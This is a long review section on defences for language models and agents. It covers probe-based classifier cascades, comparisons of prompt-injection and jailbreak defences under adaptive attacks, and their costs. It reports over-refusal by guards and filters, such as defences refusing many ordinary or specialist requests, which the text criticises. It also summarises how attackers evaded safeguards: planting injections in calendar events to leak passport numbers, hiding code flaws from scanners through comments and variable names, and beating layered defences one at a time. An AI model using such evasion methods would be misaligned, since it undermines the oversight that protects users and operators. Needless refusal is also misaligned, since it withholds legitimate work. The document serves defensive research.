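In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm in the first stage only costs some extra computing, so it can afford to be oversensitive. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cost is

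1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

or 43%. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more is to make it cheaper. (The actual cost fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, because the researchers also made the second stage itself about three times cheaper.)

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Because the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the cascade uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. This is about an eighth of the 43%, which matches the roughly eightfold saving they report. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation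 Constitutional Classifiers*.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two conversations may open with the same harmless question, and only one may later become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could treat the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, which stops one odd word from setting off an alarm.

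The second stage averages the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. On a fixed set of past jailbreaks, the two together did much better than either alone. The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, and their scores matched less closely than those of two separate classifiers did, even though all had learned from similar data.

One weakness of a cascade is that the second stage checks only what the first stage escalates. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade catches only about 90%. The developers therefore set the first stage to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, but it might miss a new kind of attack.

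Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This result calls for some caution. Participants in the bounty had found no jailbreak that made the model answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But according to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Automated attacks have since succeeded against strong classifiers.

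### False alarms when attacks are rare

In December 2025, the final system ran in a shadow deployment, judging real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it, and flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% reduction from the first version's 0.38%. In the table, however, the old design flags only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flag less than the final one. Much of the improvement since 2025 therefore seems to come from better-tuned thresholds and training, and little from the probes.

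Even at a rate this low, most flags are false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the system handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A flag rate of 0.05% means 50,000 flags. Even if the system catches all 100 harmful exchanges, the other 49,900 flags are false, so only one flag in 500 is real. For at least half the flags to be real, the system could wrongly flag no more than one harmless exchange in a million.

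How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Cutting off one answer in 2,000 is a small nuisance, but suspending a user's account after a single flag would be indefensible. Checking all 50,000 by hand at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single flag. If false alarms were independent, a user with 100 harmless exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more.

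False alarms, however, fall mainly on people whose work resembles the forbidden topic, so they are not independent. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.7% of harmless security requests but only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, even though a session contains far more text. A toxicologist or a security engineer could easily receive three false flags.

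Developers can account for how rare attacks are when they set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave a false alarm on a harmless security question a twenty-fifth of that weight, which protects most users from false alarms but exposes security professionals to more of them.

### Whether a supervisor shares the model's weaknesses

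One objection to AI supervision is that the supervisor is also a neural network, so a jailbreak that fools the guarded model may also fool a supervisor built the same way. Suppose each fails on 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, the supervisor adds nothing. The detector experiments of 2017 support the objection, since a single small change to a picture could fool both the detector and the model it guarded.

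Sharma and colleagues have the most direct evidence against it. They built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the classifiers guarded. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both. The input classifier therefore stopped about six in seven of the attacks that had beaten its twin. Attackers had written these prompts against the full system, so it wasn't an easy set. (The 14% is low partly because many attackers had reworded the questions until they asked for something less harmful.)

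The usual explanation is that a model with a narrow task is easier to defend. A chatbot has to follow instructions on any subject and in any style, which jailbreaks exploit, whereas a classifier only has to score one kind of harm. Its developers can train it on hundreds of thousands of examples near a single boundary and set it to flag doubtful cases. The probe of Alfano and colleagues fits this explanation because it performed about as well as a much larger general-purpose model, although training on the examiner's labels also helped.

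Narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because the image detectors had a narrow task too. What the attacker loses by evading detection probably matters more. Evading the detector of Metzen and colleagues required changes about a third larger, but they were still invisible, so the attacker lost nothing of value. Someone who disguises a request for weapons advice still needs a correct and complete answer, and the drop from 74% to 32% on science questions shows how much a disguise can degrade answers. This protection is weaker where a short or simple answer would be enough to do harm.

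Anthropic argues that reading the guarded model's own activations reduces the problem of shared weaknesses, because an attacker can trick a model's final output more easily than its internal activity. A probe can also read a coded request after the model has decoded it, so Ball and colleagues' theorem about small filters doesn't rule out probes. But the 2017 detector also read inner layers, and an attacker with the gradients beat it. Companies that keep their weights private deny attackers those gradients. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can compute the gradients, and users can run the model without its supervisor.

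## Several defences tested against the same attackers

Most of the results so far come from separate studies, each with its own attacks, models and definition of success, so a defence with a 5% attack success rate in one paper may be weaker than a defence with 40% in another. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 allow fairer comparisons because they tested several defences against the same attacks, mostly prompt injections.

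### Twelve defences against determined attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences for language models. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. One method was an automated search in which a language model kept revising an injection in response to feedback. Another trained the attacking model itself by trial and error. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

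The table shows attack success rates by family of defence. For defences tested on several models, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Family | Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (an optimized safety instruction) | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 4–10% in the inventors' tests | 100% |
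| Training | StruQ | near 0% in the inventors' tests | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 2% in the inventors' tests | 96% |
| Injection detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Injection detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Injection detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Injection detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | near 0% in the inventors' tests | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

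The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel hides a key in a test prompt and checks whether a model can still repeat it after reading the untrusted text. Its 80% figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model attempts the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any details of how the defence worked and in 95% with full details, so secrecy gave only modest protection.

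Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ between defences. The attack budgets were large, but the injection search seldom needed all 800 attempts allowed per scenario. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence.

### Comparing with no defence at all

The injection defences, apart from StruQ and Data Sentinel, all faced the same search on the same 80 scenarios, so comparing them with an undefended model is reasonable. Spotlighting hardly helped Gemini even against the static attack, whose success rate fell only from 30% to 28%. The rate was 1% when spotlighting was used with Meta SecAlign, but that model was already trained to ignore injections and had a rate of only 5% without spotlighting.

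The static test revealed little about GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no defence. Spotlighting lowered this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, while PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The drop with Spotlighting is some evidence against that, although results can vary a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues also expect that a search with a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

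PIGuard was the strongest detector, partly because it also blocked legitimate material. With PIGuard in place, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

### People against automated search

In the 29 scenarios that both the competition's participants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One automated run is therefore about as good as one strong participant.

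The share of submissions that succeeded is a less useful measure, because the competition rewarded the shortest successful injection and people had a reason to keep submitting variations after they had succeeded. A high rate may only mean that someone found a working injection early and spent the rest of the time shortening it. The share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. It rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this may not mean that spotlighting made the model easier to attack.

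### Eight defences on Gemini

In a similar comparison, Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 without the other safeguards that surround the public version. The attacker planted text in a calendar event to try to make the model send out the user's passport number. The same text had to work across 500 conversations the attacker had never seen, which is harder than in the twelve-defence study, where the search could tailor its injection to each scenario. Even so, finding a highly successful text for the undefended model cost less than $10.

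The table gives the success rate of the best of three automated attacks.

| Defence | Attacks made for the undefended model | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections, placed before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning, placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
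| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attacks did worse than the old ones against two of the defences, the perplexity filter and the classifier that reads the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system gave the search poor guidance, much as masked gradients mislead attacks on image classifiers. A real attacker would reuse the old attack, so the more realistic success rates are 99.8% against the perplexity filter and 68.2% against the classifier.

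Only two defences kept the rate low under both kinds of attack. The more successful was the classifier that never sees the untrusted text. It checks whether the model's action makes sense given the user's request, so an attacker can influence it only through what the model does. If a user asks for a summary of a meeting, sending a passport number is suspicious whatever the calendar entry contained.

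The warning told the model not to reveal private information. Shi and colleagues think that its position at the end of the prompt explains much of its advantage over the examples. The warning also forbade exactly what the attacker wanted. It could hinder a user who wants to send someone a passport number. The eight-way comparison covered only this kind of theft, so both results may overstate protection against other attacks.

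### What adversarial fine-tuning added

Google then used its automated attacks to generate training examples for Gemini 2.5. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues point out that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

New attacks on Gemini 2.5 gave mixed results:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
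|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over fluent text | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Fluent text revised with a critic's advice | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Fluent text with random tokens added | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. An attacker would choose the most effective method, however, and the success rate of that method fell by about half for email and hardly at all for the calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which probably explains some of the difference. The training also worked far better against random tokens than against fluent text, as adversarial training had in earlier experiments on jailbreaks.

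Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues note that a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack, which may have hidden part of its benefit.

### Three defences for code scanners

Language models can check new code for security flaws before a company accepts it. An attacker wants to hide a known flaw from the model without changing what the program does. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six models on 5,000 flawed functions written in C or C++. They put optimized text in five places that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as comments and variable names. For five of the six models, at least one of the five edits hid 87% or more of the flaws that the model had originally caught. The figure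 for GPT-5 Mini was 44%, but it was tested only with text optimized on another model.

They then tested one defence from each of three families. The table shows how often each edit hid a flaw from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Where the attacker put the text | No defence | Input cleaning | Smoothing | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.0% | 0% | – | 0.2% |
| Disabled block of code | 99.0% | 0% | – | 0% |
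| Unused macro | 65.5% | 0% | – | 16.9% |
| Branch that never runs | 86.7% | 86.7% | – | 68.2% |
| Variable name | 43.5% | 43.5% | 34.6% | 89.6% |

Input cleaning deletes comments and instructions to the compiler's preprocessor. It works perfectly against three of the edits because the attacker's text never reaches the model. This is more reliable than rounding off colours in a picture, which only disturbs the attack. But cleaning can't delete variable names, which the program needs, and this cleaner also left the dead branches in place.

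Smoothing took a majority vote over five copies of the code, each with up to two variables randomly renamed. On two other models it helped even less, lowering the attack's success rate from 85.4% to 82.7% and from 16.3% to 14.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the optimized names withstand small random changes. A simpler explanation may be that most of the copies usually still contain the attack. If a function has ten variables and the attacker has renamed one, renaming two at random removes the attacker's name from one copy in five on average, and the chance of removing it from at least three of the five copies is about 6%.

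Fine-tuning gave the most uneven result. Sun and colleagues trained the model on all five edits, then optimized new text against the trained model. Three of the attacks nearly stopped working or became much weaker, but attacks through variable names became twice as successful, a rise of 46 points. This result comes from a single run, but repeated runs on the untrained model varied by about 11 points, much too little to explain the rise.

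Adversarial training gave little protection against an attacker who can choose among the edits. The share of detected flaws that were still detected under all five attacks rose from 0.13% to 3.88%. The trained model also caught fewer flaws in unaltered code, 24.7% instead of 31.0%.

### When the attacker may try again

Testing a model with a single attack attempt can make it look almost invulnerable. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports contests in which language models attacked one another in 21 office-style scenarios, such as reviewing a vendor or drafting replies to customers. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see the target's earlier answers, but the target had no memory of earlier attempts. This table shows the share of each model's 315 contests that the attacker had won after a given number of attempts.

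| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Attackers' success rates were still rising when the attempts ran out. Having more attempts doesn't fully explain the increase. Across all three models, the first attempt succeeded in 0.3% of contests. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 5% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.4%. In a separate experiment that directly tested the effect of learning, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't won none, although both had 15 attempts.

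Letting the *target* remember earlier attempts had the opposite effect, reducing the success rate from 57% to 31% in a set of three scenarios. This would help a real system only if the operator could connect one conversation with the next, because an attacker can always open a new one.

Jain and colleagues also tested a defensive paragraph that tells the model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, it cut the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. The benefit was concentrated in two scenarios where the attacker pretended to have authority, in which the attacker's wins fell from 23 out of 90 to none. The paragraph made no difference in a scenario where the attacker tried to extract a password (18 wins out of 45 with and without it).

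The models also had different weaknesses. In a larger test, attackers got the password from Claude in 30 of 60 contests, from GPT-5.4 in 6 and from Gemini in 3. When they forged reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, they fooled Gemini 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude never. The overall averages don't show these differences, so a company choosing a model for one task should give more weight to the results on that task than to the average.

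Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful sequences of attacks and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% on the other two models. Testing a model with attacks that beat a different one can therefore make it look much safer than it is. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks are still common. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) begins its comparison of seven defences with attacks made for undefended models. Its own defence cut the success rate of one such attack on Gemini 3 Flash from 29.4% to 8.4%, but this result doesn't show how well the defence would work against someone who attacked the defended system.

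### Whether layers multiply

Since no single defence stopped everything, the obvious response is to use several. As with an AI supervisor and the model it guards, their miss rates multiply only if their failures are independent. In general,

share that passes both = share that passes the first × share of *those* that also passes the second

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, and half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, then 5% get past both, rather than the 1% expected if the defences failed independently.

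The benefit of combining defences can depend heavily on which ones are paired. In the replayed attacks, those that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If the same pattern held for models acting as guards, putting Gemini behind GPT-5.4 would add little protection, while putting GPT-5.4 behind Gemini would add a lot. For the code scanners, input cleaning and fine-tuning would be a poor pairing because both worked best against text in comments, disabled blocks and macros. Using them together would probably still leave the scanners highly vulnerable to attacks through variable names.

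The twelve-defence study has the most direct data on layering defences. Meta SecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, so comparing the two shows what that training adds to each of the other defences. The medians include only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Other defence | Success, Llama | Success, Meta SecAlign | Median attempts, Llama | Median attempts, Meta SecAlign |
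|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 99% | 14 | 37 |
| Sandwiching | 100% | 99% | 17 | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

Except with MELON, the extra layer barely changed how often the search succeeded, though the search took roughly two to six times as many attempts. An automated attacker working in private could easily make these extra attempts, but an operator might notice 93 suspicious messages.

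If 10% of attempts pass one defence, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 7 independent attempts. If adding a second defence lowers the pass rate to 1%, it takes about 69. But an attacker who can tell which defence blocked an attempt may be able to beat them one at a time. That could take about 10 attempts for each defence, or 20 in total, instead of an average of 100 to beat both together. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered system against which a standard attack succeeded 0% of the time, then raised the success rate to 71% by attacking the layers in turn. Giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request would probably make this harder.

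Combining defences can still help. When Shi and colleagues added the warning to the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5, the strongest attack in the calendar scenario succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for fine-tuning alone and 10.8% for the warning on Gemini 2.0. Most of the protection evidently came from the warning, and another run of the search might change the small gap between 10.8% and 6.2%. The evidence from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers is stronger, since the input and output classifiers each stopped most of the attacks that had beaten the layers before them. The input classifier checked the request and the output classifier checked the answer, so a disguise that got past the first did not automatically get past the second.

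## Measured costs in accuracy, refusals, computing and delay

Most traffic to a deployed system is harmless, so a defence's side effects mostly affect honest users. Few studies measure these effects for several defences at once, and the broadest study's results don't support its advice.

### Eleven defences on six open models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven jailbreak defences on six small open models, measuring safety, false refusals and computing for each, and accuracy on three of the models. All six models are out of date, so the comparisons between defences matter more than the absolute numbers.

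The table gives selected results for Mistral 7B, in percent except for the last column. People wrote the ordinary requests for a chatbot. The "alarming" requests are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Defence | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming requests refused | Maths accuracy | Health accuracy | Law accuracy | Seconds per answer |
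|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 55 | 42 | 24 | 12.3 |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5 | 43.3 | 11.6 | 55 | 42 | 24 | 13.5 |
| Retokenization | 25.5 | 29.0 | 12.9 | 32 | 13 | 11 | 9.1 |
| Paraphrasing | 31.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 18.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 44 | 41 | 24 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard | 25.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 55 | 14 | 9 | 12.3 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0 | 67.7 | 80.8 | 1 | 10 | 23 | 13.1 |

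Self-Defend has the model examine each request before answering it. On five of the six models it let through at most 2% of unsafe questions, but it made Mistral nearly useless. It did much less harm to Llama 3.1, where unsafe answers fell from 7.5% to 1.5% and refusals of ordinary requests rose only from 1.6% to 4.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence will reduce usefulness by the same amount on a different model.

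SmoothLLM's overhead was much more predictable. It answers several altered copies of each prompt, and the amount of text generated rose about sixfold on all six models. On Llama 3.1, the delay rose from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds and the energy per answer from about 3,000 to 17,900 joules. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the delay but wouldn't reduce the energy used.

Llama Guard raised the input on Llama 3.1 from 67 to 789 tokens per request, yet the delay hardly changed. Models read tokens in parallel but write them one at a time, so extra input takes far less time than extra output. (A customer who pays by the token would still notice it.)

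Llama Guard left maths scores intact on all three models tested, but health scores fell from 42–53% to 14–15% and law scores from 24–31% to 9–10%, possibly because some versions of Llama Guard treat specialized medical and legal advice as a category of harm. A fault in the scoring seems at least as likely, because another defence, which only adds a reminder to behave responsibly, gave Llama 3.1 the same 15% in health and 9% in law. Guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so the scoring program may have failed to find the answers.

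### Checking the study's advice

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, every model fully refused 43–45% of ordinary requests with the perplexity filter, compared with 2–3% without it. The filter reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by at most 3.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call simple rules such as this filter "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants because it barely affects accuracy or computing, but their refusal figures are evidence against that recommendation.

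Accuracy tests miss this problem because exam questions are long and fluent. A casual request may be only a few words long, so one odd word can push its average over the limit. A more lenient limit would presumably cause fewer refusals, so the 43% applies to this setting, not to every perplexity filter. Still, anyone considering the filter as a default should first test it on their own traffic.

The safety test is also too narrow to support the other recommendations. It consists of plainly unsafe questions, with no jailbreak attached and no attacker adapting to the defence. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM are designed to stop optimized attack strings, so the test did not measure their main benefit. It therefore provides no evidence for the advice to use SmoothLLM in adversarial settings.

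Zhang and colleagues recommend Llama Guard for moderate-risk consumer products, but its effect on unsafe answers ranged from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise. A filter on the output can't make a model answer more questions, so the rise must come from random variation or inconsistent labelling. The falls are hardly larger and may have the same causes. Results against adaptive attacks are even less encouraging. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) ran two automated jailbreak searches against DeepSeek V4 Flash. Llama Guard 3 lowered the success rate of one from 98% to 97.9%, and of the other from 50% to 40%.

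### False refusals in specialist work

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that their Constitutional Classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same robustness, so a company can reduce false refusals by paying for more computing.

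Claude Fable 5, a newer system, shows a similar pattern. It scored 93.2% on graduate-level science questions, but 55.6% with its safeguards active, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If the test counted blocked answers as wrong, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative and says that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

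Sending a blocked request to a weaker model lowers performance much less than refusing it. On a test of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks and that diversion lowered the score by less than a point. The estimate of the drop is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

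As of September 2026, Anthropic charges users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but it may also charge a biologist whose harmless request is blocked by mistake.

### Supervising an agent at every step

An agent may call tools dozens of times during one task, and a guard that checks every call must run just as often. In tests by Le and colleagues on 286 coding tasks, Llama Guard 3 and GuardAgent, which uses a language model to check each proposed action, both roughly quadrupled token use. Static injections hidden in the agent's material succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 44% with Llama Guard and 28% with GuardAgent.

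Le and colleagues' own defence writes rules from past attacks and adds the relevant ones to the agent's instructions. The agent used fewer tokens with this defence than with none, because it refused harmful tasks early instead of completing them. That saving would mostly disappear on harmless tasks. The token count also leaves out an extra call to the same model to review each finished task.

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) measured cost in dollars. Their agent fixed software faults using GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model, first on 85 tasks without attacks and then in 340 runs with an attack. The costs and completion rates in this table come from the runs without attacks.

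| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Guard calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | $0.0095 | 0 |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 28.8% | 63.5% | $0.0107 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 on the first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | $0.0100 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 on every tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | $0.0289 | 38.1 |
| Drift (checks actions against a plan) | 83.5% | 67.1% | $0.0360 | 35.3 |
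| AgentSentinel (stops harmful processes) | 33.8% | 76.5% | $0.0442 | 63.7 |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | $0.0131 | 7.8 |

Llama Guard, run on every tool call, stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls, including 72% of harmless ones, especially those that wrote files or ran scripts. Even a much lower rate would be a problem over a long task. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of calls at random, 32% of tasks with 38 calls will have at least one wrong block. At 10%, 98% will. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured a 10% rate of wrong blocks for Llama Guard 3 on a standard set of agent tasks, where it caught only 54% of injections. The guard is trained to detect harmful content, which an injected instruction to send an email may not contain.

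AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. A typical task involved about 28,000 of them, and sending each to a language model would have cost about $13 and taken 25 hours. Fixed rules settled 97% of the decisions and stored earlier decisions settled almost all the rest, which left about eight for the model. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one request during 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of tool calls failed, because most programs can carry on after one denied request.

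These are the inventors' own results against attacks that did not adapt to AgentBouncer. The method also raised the time per task from 60 to 108 seconds.

Guards that run less often can add much less computing. *The Price of Safety* (2026) found that four defences for an agent's stored memories each added 0% to 3% to token use in ordinary conversations, and 4.5% when combined. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found no significant overhead from changing the prompt or fine-tuning, moderate delays from detectors, and large delays from checking each action.

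Other defences save little computing and also restrict what the agent can do. CaMeL fixes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. In tests by *AgentSys* (2026), it stopped every injection, but the agent completed only 30% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under spotlighting. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most can't support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads while working, such as "do whatever this email asks".

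### Delay adds up too

A guard that takes under a second may be fast enough for a chatbot but too slow for an agent. *RealGuard*, a guard with eight billion parameters, took 57 milliseconds per decision, while a guard of the same size that wrote out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds. Over 38 consecutive checks, the delay adds up to about 2 seconds for RealGuard and 30 seconds for the other guard. RealGuard was also slightly more accurate on users' requests.

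Averages can hide slow responses. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a simple classifier that took 53 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% of checks took at least 326 milliseconds. A task with 38 independent checks has about a one in three chance of including at least one that slow.

Developers seldom have all these numbers for the defence they are considering. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 papers that proposed or tested defences for agents. Only 18 of them, about 20%, reported security, delay, usefulness and cost together. Another 36 discussed cost only in words or in theory. The reported delays ranged from 0.06 milliseconds to about 30 minutes, but the survey warns against ranking them because the tasks were so different.

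### Keeping a defence current

These measurements rarely include upkeep because most tests last days or weeks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) simulated ten months of service using dated jailbreaks and harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, kept the average miss rate at 0.3% while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognize most new versions and learn from them. It won't work for a completely new kind of attack, which the detector would label harmless and then learn to ignore, so someone still has to look for those. The data is also old, and the attackers weren't trying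 to evade this detector, so upkeep against determined attackers probably takes more work.

Le and colleagues tested how much continued updating helps a defence against adaptive attack. With no defence, the attacker succeeded against 23.4% of targets in one long run. The success rate fell to 13.4% with a defence that stopped learning after the first 100 targets, and to 9.4% with one that kept learning.

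### Where each family's cost falls

| Family | Before use | On every request | Lost usefulness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input modification | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for simple filters, an extra model run for paraphrasing | Small for image resizing, severe for a badly set filter | New rules and limits |
| Randomized smoothing | Training on noisy inputs | One model run per copy, up to 100,000 for an image certificate | Lower accuracy as noise increases | Little, unless the model or the threat model changes |
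| AI supervision | Training a guard, or writing instructions for a judge | From about 1% extra for probe-based classifiers to four times the tokens for some agent guards | False refusals, mainly in specialist work | Retraining as attacks or the guarded model change |
| Adversarial training | Several times the computing of ordinary training | Nothing | Often lower ordinary accuracy | Retraining the protected model |

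Adversarial training is more attractive for a large service, which can spread the one-off training computation over many requests. If attacks change often, a separate guard has the advantage that developers can update it without retraining the main model.

### A worked budget

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on one million tasks a month and attackers target 100 of them. Each successful attack costs the company $500, and each ordinary task that fails because of the defence costs $0.50 in repeated work. All four figures are assumptions. The fees, completion rates and attack success rates come from Joos and Pradel's measurements. The calculation excludes small improvements in completion, which are probably due to chance.

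| Defence | Model fees | Lost tasks | Successful attacks | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9,500 | – | $49,700 | $59,200 |
| AgentSpec | $10,700 | $39,700 | $14,400 | $64,800 |
| Llama Guard 4 on every tool call | $28,900 | $351,500 | $5,700 | $386,100 |
| AgentSentinel | $44,200 | – | $16,900 | $61,100 |
| AgentBouncer | $13,100 | – | $5,300 | $18,400 |

AgentSpec makes no calls to a guard model, but its rules block so much ordinary work that the company would do slightly better with no defence. The figure for lost tasks is uncertain because the experiment had only 85 tasks. AgentSentinel loses no work, but its fees use up everything it saves.

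AgentBouncer adds $3,600 a month in fees, which the company recovers if it faces at least nine attacks a month. But if attackers adapted and succeeded 95% of the time, the total cost would rise to $60,600, more than the cost of having no defence. The budget leaves out the extra 47 seconds per task, which adds up to about 13,000 hours a month but matters only if people are waiting for the results.

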